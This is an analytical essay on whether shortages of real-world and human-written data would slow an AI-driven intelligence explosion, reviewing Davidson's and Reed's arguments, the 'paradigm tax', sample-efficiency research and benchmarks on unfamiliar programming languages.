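In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect progress to depend on use outside the laboratory, though they describe this as the median outcome rather than a certainty. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains the process they have in mind, in which inventions lead to products, people start to use them, and organisations and laws change to allow better use. Each early stage can improve only with feedback from the later ones.

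The blog's example is Waymo, whose self-driving cars took about 20 years to develop. Driving shows how long it can take to check an answer even when everyone agrees on the goal. If human drivers caused a certain kind of serious accident once every 10 million miles, a company would need about 30 million miles without such an accident to be 95% confident that a new driving system is at least as safe. A thousand cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take about seven months to drive that far.

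Better algorithms would not shorten this test, but more cars would, and so would a simulator the company had good reason to trust. Other tests are harder to speed up. AI as Normal Technology notes that clinical trials can require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

But learning a skill may take less real-world data than testing it. A person learns to drive in a few dozen hours, so the 20 years spent developing self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently machines learn more than how much real-world experience driving requires. If an intelligence explosion produced AI that learned as efficiently as people do, it might need little real-world data to learn a new job, although proving that it was safe could still take months.

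### Do learning algorithms carry over?

Davidson, writing for Forethought, expects an intelligence explosion to improve the learning algorithm, which carries over to new fields better than a trained network does. The Transformer began as a way to process text, and researchers later used it for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savannah, and people now use it to learn string theory.

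Davidson adds that AI companies would be better placed than evolution, which did not select people for modern work, because a company could deliberately search for an algorithm that transfers and measure its progress. He proposes developing the algorithm on some digital tasks, testing it on different digital tasks and a few real ones, and repeating this until it transfers well. For instance, an algorithm developed on coding and mathematics might have to learn the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and complicated government computer systems. If it could transfer across gaps that large, he thinks it would probably also transfer across the remaining gap to real-world work.

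Cunningham and colleagues allow for a similar outcome. A narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while people use it. That could quickly broaden a narrow acceleration.

Reed had considered this possibility in May and repeated his answer in a recording that August, shortly before Davidson's article appeared. He doubts that automated researchers could tell which of two learning algorithms was better unless they could try both on a diverse set of real problems, which he notes evolution had.

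Davidson's test is a partial answer, because a laboratory can assemble a very wide range of digital tasks inside the data centre. But Goodhart's law applies to this test too, because each time the laboratory revises its algorithm after seeing results on the second group of tasks, those tasks become part of the target. The laboratory could hold back some tasks for a final check and have AI write new ones, but tasks written by AI would reflect the AI's existing assumptions about the work.

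The examples of transfer also support Davidson less than they appear to. Hunters on the savannah had to learn from delayed results and incomplete information, and deal with people whose intentions they could not see. Human learning therefore went from messy problems to tidy ones such as mathematics, while an algorithm developed in a data centre would have to go the other way. AlphaZero moved only between games with exact rules. The Transformer did move to messier material, but researchers trained it on large amounts of data in each new field. Its success there shows that the design works in many fields, but not that it can learn a new one from a few examples.

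Davidson doesn't need an algorithm that transfers perfectly, because his plan includes some real tasks and a laboratory's own research supplies many more. A stricter version of his test would keep work that people judge slowly and imperfectly out of development and use it only for the test. For example, a laboratory could develop an algorithm on mathematics and games, then give it a hundred past decisions by the maintainers of one software project. It could then compare how often the maintainers accepted later fixes from the AI and from a human newcomer who had read the same decisions. Davidson would expect a good enough algorithm to keep up with the newcomer, but Reed would doubt that the laboratory could have found such an algorithm.

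## What happens once AI research goes beyond what humans have written down?

Automated researchers would start with everything that people have published about neural networks. As an intelligence explosion progressed, their work would depend more on their own discoveries, which no person would have explained, taught or used. Human training data would therefore help them less.

Davidson's September 2026 article for Forethought describes two ways that going beyond human writing would slow the loop. One is the human-quality ceiling, past which a laboratory can't improve its training data by collecting better work from people. The other is the paradigm tax, the resources an AI needs to master a technique that no human has written about. He thinks an explosion could happen despite both, partly because he expects AI to need far fewer examples than it does today.

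### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson places the ceiling at roughly the best data that a laboratory could easily get from human experts or from things they have built. A demonstration by a skilled undergraduate falls below it, and one by a future superintelligence would be above it. He admits that "easily" makes the boundary vague. Turning a human-built program into a slightly harder exercise still counts as drawing on people, but a long effort to construct something much harder doesn't.

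Most of what laboratories do today to improve data quality brings the data closer to this line. Filtering removes text far below it, rewriting good text produces more material near it, and experts such as Project Mercury's bankers supply material almost at it. In each case, the laboratory only had to extract quality that already existed in somebody's mind or software.

Once AI research goes beyond what humans have written down, AI would have to produce its own examples of better work. It could train on the results of longer thinking, as in amplification and distillation, or build tasks whose best solutions are better than any existing software. Both methods would use some of the laboratory's fixed stock of chips.

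Experts already help make some data of this kind by setting problems whose solutions they can check but not find. Davidson concludes that quality would keep improving past the ceiling, but each gain would take more effort.

In mathematics, the effort may be affordable. OpenAI estimated that Astra's ten solutions to open problems cost about $200 each. If ten attempts failed for every success and each attempt cost the same, a solution would cost $2,200, and 100,000 of them would cost $220 million. That is less than half of what Mercor earned from AI companies in the first half of 2026. Examples of research judgement better than any person's have no comparable price, because nobody has a reliable way to recognise them.

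AI will also surpass humans in some skills long before others, so a laboratory would reach the limits of different kinds of human data at different times. That would spread the slowdown over much of the intelligence explosion. The last skills to reach this limit would probably be the hardest to check, for which making better data from scratch takes the most resources.

### The paradigm tax

Davidson guesses that at the start of the explosion, when AI systems alone match a company's human researchers, the two together would supply about ten times as much research labour as the people alone. If labour accounts for about half of research progress, software would improve roughly three times as fast, since 10^0.5 is about 3.2.

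At this point, there would be many copies of AI, and they would think faster and know about more subjects than people, but they would still need many more examples to learn something new. AI may not be able to match people at research without mastering the parts for which little data exists. Forethought answers that people would keep doing those parts, and that AI working alone could get by with constant checking and very long thinking, while its other advantages made up for the slowdown.

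Weak sample efficiency does little harm while AI works on techniques that people have described millions of times. It matters more once AI has invented techniques as important as mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. AI might also invent new programming languages and new ways of organising research, and the old RL environments wouldn't teach either. AI could then be worse than people at working with its own inventions, even if it had matched them on earlier techniques.

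Discovering a technique doesn't mean understanding it well. Davidson's comparison is general relativity, which physicists understand far better now than Einstein did in 1917.

### One technique, from discovery to mastery

Suppose an automated researcher finds a replacement for attention, the part of the Transformer that lets each token use information from the others. A small model trained with the replacement reaches the usual score with a third less compute. The lab now has some code, a log of results and a write-up of perhaps 10,000 tokens.

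Other copies of the model can read the write-up in their prompts, install the replacement at once, and repeat the experiment. But they don't know why training sometimes becomes unstable, which settings matter, or which published findings about attention no longer hold. People spent years working these things out for the Transformer.

The laboratory can also add the write-up to the next model's training data, where it would be 10,000 tokens among trillions. Meta's Llama 3, for example, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026).

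A language model learns a concept poorly from a single document. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) treats text as if a writer first chose a concept, such as the transformer, and then wrote one of many possible documents about it. A model trained on many of these documents can find what they have in common. With only one, it can't easily separate the principle from the incidental details of a single experiment, such as the dataset, model size or coding choices.

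*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that continuing a model's pretraining directly on a small set of documents was an ineffective way to teach it their contents. Its remedy was to have AI expand the set into a much larger synthetic one before training on it.

Teaching a model even a single claim can take a lot of text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that treated a false statement as true. The models typically began to act as if they believed it after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Document variety mattered most for implausible statements. Using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, with the same total amount of training, worked just as well for plausible statements, but belief in one implausible statement fell from 80% to 50%.

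True discoveries are probably easier to teach than falsehoods, because they fit the rest of what a model knows, but these figures give a rough idea of how much text is needed. If mastering the replacement for attention required learning 1,000 facts at 5 million tokens each, the laboratory would need 5 billion tokens, about one three-thousandth of Llama 3's training text. A leading laboratory could easily generate that much.

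Making the text accurate would take more computing power, because AI can't accurately describe how the replacement behaves in a larger model, or alongside another new technique, until someone has tested it. Even one experiment per fact would require 1,000 training runs, on chips that the laboratory also needs to find the next technique.

The laboratory would also have less time to recover this cost. Dwarkesh's *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that AI companies can afford very inefficient training because they spread its cost over billions of uses. If a better technique replaced the new one after a month, the laboratory could spread the cost of teaching the new one over only a month of use.

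Davidson expects labs to adopt a technique only if its benefit exceeds the tax. Some slowdown would remain, because labs would skip some techniques that would have been worth using if people had already written about them.

### Tests with unfamiliar languages and libraries

Programming languages offer a way to test the paradigm tax today, because people have written a vast amount of code in some and almost none in others. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave leading models the same 80 problems in both kinds of language. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but models solved only 0–11% in languages such as Brainfuck and Whitespace. Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public projects as each of the obscure languages.

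These scores exaggerate the tax, because the inventors of the obscure languages made them difficult on purpose. FORM, a language physicists use for symbolic algebra, is a more practical example. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models without documentation on three benchmarks. On two of them, no model wrote a single valid program, including a model with 756 billion parameters on the larger one. On the third, where the problems depended less on FORM's peculiarities, the best model completed about 47%.

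Models do much better when they can experiment. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma and Thorat (2026) let six coding agents edit files and run programs in four obscure languages. For two of these languages, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly, then corrected those programs until the results worked.

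When Sharma and Thorat gave two weaker models Python helper code from the strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.6, the models' results improved sharply, although the code contained no solutions. A third, even weaker model continued to do badly. An automated researcher could likewise share a new technique as a tool, without waiting for thousands of documents about it, as long as the other models are good enough to use the tool.

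*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) tested a similar approach on Cangjie, a new general-purpose language. An agent that could explore the documentation and test its code did significantly better than models trained on the language or given relevant passages in their prompts. The method relied on good documentation and informative error messages, which a newly invented technique may not have.

When models have only text to learn from, worked examples help most. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a model on software functions it had never seen, giving it different kinds of information about each. Examples of use helped more than any other single kind. Combining examples with a description of each function's inputs and outputs worked nearly as well as giving the model all the information.

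On all 16 measures in *To See is Not to Master* (2026), a model trained on synthetic examples of a private library beat one given such examples in its prompt. This suggests that AI can overcome the paradigm tax with data it makes itself, at least for a library that people have already built and documented.

Outdated human writing can also hinder models. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to eight Python libraries. Without full documentation, only 43% of their code ran. With structured documentation and larger models, the figure still reached only 66%, partly because the models kept using outdated patterns. Similarly, if AI replaced attention with a new design, later models would still learn from millions of documents based on the old one.

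All these tests give a model quick feedback, because a faulty program in an unfamiliar language fails within seconds. But a new training method may seem to work until a much larger run shows that it doesn't. AI researchers could also learn by experiment, as the coding agents did, but far more slowly, and every experiment would use some of the laboratory's chips.

### How far AI is from learning like people

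The paradigm tax would shrink if AI could learn a technique from a few papers and some practice, as a good researcher does. Today's models are far from that. Dwarkesh estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to nearly a million times as many. Davidson gives a similar gap of five to six orders of magnitude.

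The comparison may be unfair, since evolution spent a very long time shaping the human brain. Dwarkesh replies that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes, so evolution can't have stored anything like a pretrained network in it. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

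People also learn from sight, sound and touch, which would raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But Dwarkesh notes that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in much less language than others and are just as intelligent. He adds that prior experience can't explain why an educated person can learn a new programming language without 100 teachers, while a pretrained model still needs so much material for each new skill.

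Larger models learn more from each token, so one might hope to close the gap by making them as large as a brain. The Chinchilla scaling law shows why this would not be enough. With N parameters and D tokens, a model's error is approximately:

error = E + a / N^0.34 + b / D^0.28

When a lab divides its compute efficiently between model size and training data, the parameter term in the model's error is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model has no parameter term, so its data term can be 1.82 times as large for the same error. The amount of data can then fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Dwarkesh puts this factor at about 10, which is tiny compared with the gap between models and people in how much data they need to learn.

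He takes this as a sign that people learn in a different way, not that they are larger models. His conclusion also matters for Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how far software can improve, which treats the brain as having too little data for its size. Their estimate implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years, and Forethought's November podcast discusses why Davidson's colleague James Tillman doubts it. If brains don't follow the Chinchilla law, the law can't show how much better than a brain AI could become.

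### What training on limited data has gained

Researchers have begun to measure how much more a model can learn from a fixed amount of text. The simplest way to get more from the text is to train on it more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training on the same text about four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text, but that the gains shrink quickly after that.

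Further passes cause overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues reduced overfitting with much stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small. They also trained several models separately on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling.

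| Method | Tokens of real text | Amount of text the result is worth |
|---|---|---|
| One model with strong weight decay | 200 million | 2.1 times as much |
| Five such models, averaged | 200 million | 3.75 times |
| Unlimited number and size of models (extrapolated) | 200 million | 5.2 times |
| Adding 32 AI-written paraphrases of each document | 200 million | 1.5 times |
| Adding AI-written reasoning between parts of each document | 200 million | 1.8 times |
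| Also training on text with some words hidden | 200–400 million | 1.3 times |
| Ensemble from the NanoGPT Slowrun contest | 100 million | 10 times |

The results for paraphrases and added reasoning come from a later paper by the same group, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026). The gain from paraphrases levelled off at around 32 per document. Kim and colleagues used another company's model to write the synthetic text, so some of the gain may come from what that model learned elsewhere, though they give reasons to doubt that this explains all of it.

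Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random words in the training text, which made the text harder to memorise. The last row comes from Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a contest to train the best language model on a fixed amount of text. Within a few weeks, an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens performed as well as a model normally would after training on a billion.

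The methods start from different baselines, so their gains may not multiply. Even if the best three did multiply, together they would give a gain of about 23 times (10 × 1.8 × 1.3). AI would still need at least 4,000 times as much text as a person.

The longest-running contest, BabyLM, limits models to roughly the language a child hears. Its standard tracks allow 10 million words or 100 million, about as many as a 13-year-old may have heard (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes a model at this scale that applies the same layer repeatedly, so it can do more computing on each word without more parameters to memorise with. It averaged 46.2 on three language tests, against 45.1 for the best standard model.

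Most of these methods replace data with compute. The Slowrun ensemble had 18 billion parameters for 100 million tokens of text, about 3,600 times as many as the Chinchilla rule recommends. For ten times the text, the rule recommends a model ten times as large as it does for 100 million tokens, which takes about 100 times as much compute to train. Doing without the extra text therefore took at least 36 times as much compute as using it would have. Algorithmic improvements during an explosion would increase effective compute, but if replacing data stayed this compute-intensive, much of the increase would go to making up for missing data.

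Xu and colleagues found another sign that a larger model can't easily make up for a lack of data. The Chinchilla law predicts that a shortage of text raises error by the same amount regardless of the model's size. In their experiments, error rose more for larger models, so the law probably understates how strongly large models depend on data.

On the other hand, Kim and colleagues found that averaging three mid-sized models beat the best result they predicted for a single model of any size. The limit depends on the method, as Davidson would expect. All these experiments used at most a few billion tokens, so nobody knows how much of the gain would carry over to a leading lab's training runs.

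### Other routes to learning from less

Davidson is unsure whether training a network from scratch will ever become as efficient as human learning. He is more hopeful about in-context learning, where a model learns from material in its prompt without changing its parameters. In-context learning already needs far fewer examples than training, but it works over much shorter periods than a person's learning on the job.

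He expects AI to overcome this by keeping its notes in its own internal code, which researchers call neuralese, instead of in words. Training would then teach a model how to learn, and the model would acquire particular skills while it worked. Liu and colleagues found a modest version of this. Training a model on one set of unfamiliar functions improved its work with others it had never seen, but mainly when it also received information about them.

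AI could also use a few real examples to generate synthetic ones. Davidson cites EfficientZero, a system that learned each Atari game from about two hours of play by practising in its own model of the game. This method needs a model accurate enough to practise in, which is hard to build for a technique that nobody understands yet.

RL could yield more data too. Models often take hundreds or thousands of steps before they receive a score, and scoring each step would give them much more to learn from. Davidson considers this a large one-time gain.

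If all of this failed, automated researchers could search in parallel for an entirely new approach to AI. Davidson thinks such a search would succeed, since human brains show that efficient learning is possible. Reed told Transformer that even very good automated researchers would probably be worse at inventing new paradigms, which is the kind of research this search would require.

### Would an ideal algorithm need more data?

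David Rein bets that existing data would be enough to train a superintelligence, given an ideal training algorithm. Herbie Bradley replies that finding this algorithm also takes data.

Rein is betting that AI can still learn a lot from what people have already written. Human learning supports this, because people become experts using a tiny fraction of the text that models use, and no one has read more than a small part of what others have written. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person and read everything people have written could be an expert in every field and find connections that no one has noticed.

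There is also direct evidence that models leave much of their training text unused. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models look up passages from their pretraining data while answering questions. This improved scores on a broad test of knowledge about as much as training with five times the compute.

None of this shows that the written record contains everything a superintelligence would need. Human experts learn by trying things as well as by reading. Fang and colleagues recovered facts that the models had failed to absorb, but this doesn't show that the text contains discoveries nobody has made. Even if Rein is right, he has shown only that a shortage of data doesn't rule out a superintelligence, and a laboratory would still have to find the algorithm.

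Bradley replies that the search for better algorithms itself needs data, because a laboratory has to train and test models with two algorithms to learn which is better. Davidson points out that a thousand experiments can reuse the same training text, which answers part of this objection. But test scores become a worse measure of ability when algorithms are repeatedly selected for them (Goodhart's law), so the search would need a steady supply of fresh problems, and for many skills only people can supply trustworthy ones.

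Evolution's search gives some support to both views. Its result fits into a 3-gigabyte genome, so a very efficient learning algorithm may be simple to write down. But evolution also had the diverse real problems that Reed thinks a laboratory would need. A laboratory can search far more cleverly than evolution did, but nobody has shown how much data that search would take. Bradley's reply therefore doesn't refute Rein, though it shows that his bet can't settle whether an explosion would run short of data on the way.

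### How long would the delay be?

Davidson would be surprised if the human-quality ceiling and the paradigm tax together made the explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation. He expects both to be constant handicaps, and in Forethought's podcast that November he still thought data wouldn't stop an explosion.

An invented example shows how a delay of this size could arise. Suppose each generation of AI replaces a quarter of the older techniques still in use, and AI is half as productive with techniques that humans haven't written about. Its average productivity falls to 88% of what it would otherwise be in the first generation and 66% by the fourth, but never below half. Four steps that would have taken 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months instead take about 13.7, 10.2, 7.5 and 5.4. The total rises from 29 months to 37, but each step is still shorter than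 the last.

The estimate depends heavily on how well AI handles unfamiliar techniques. If it were only a tenth as productive with unrecorded techniques, as raw scores on obscure languages roughly suggest, the same four steps would take 49 months, and the delay would keep growing towards tenfold. Agents that can run their own experiments do much better than those scores, which supports Davidson's view.

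Davidson also gives a reason to think the ceiling matters little. Data quality has been approaching human level in many fields for some time, and if software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. But he leans towards a model in which the difficulty rises suddenly at the ceiling, and in that case steady progress below it is weak evidence about what happens beyond it. Other improvements can also hide a slowdown, as he thinks reinforcement learning did in 2025.

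Fields where AI already trains on data better than any person's would be a stronger test. Mathematics is the clearest example. Progress there continued well past the limit of human data, but the field also has the best automatic checking.

The paradigm tax stays constant only if an AI invention is equally hard for AI to master whether it builds on human work or on another AI invention. Techniques usually build on one another. If AI only partly understood the technique it invented to replace attention, it would probably understand the next technique, which relied on that replacement, even less well. The tax would then grow with each generation of techniques, which could end the acceleration.

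Davidson's solution is for AI to improve its own sample efficiency early enough to master each technique before building much on it. He thinks this bottleneck would disappear once AI could learn roughly as efficiently as people. AI might even do better, since thousands of copies could practise a new technique at the same time, while no person can have ten years' experience of it. But he doesn't expect human-level efficiency until late in the explosion, so the laboratory would rely on partial gains in efficiency for most of it.

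A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that the explosion could get that far. The reader argued that research taste has to keep up with a moving frontier, which requires developing judgement from few examples. If so, AI would need to learn from roughly as few examples as humans do before progress could accelerate without more compute. The shortage of human data would then delay the start of an explosion but not slow it once it began, because an AI that learned so efficiently would no longer depend on what people had written.
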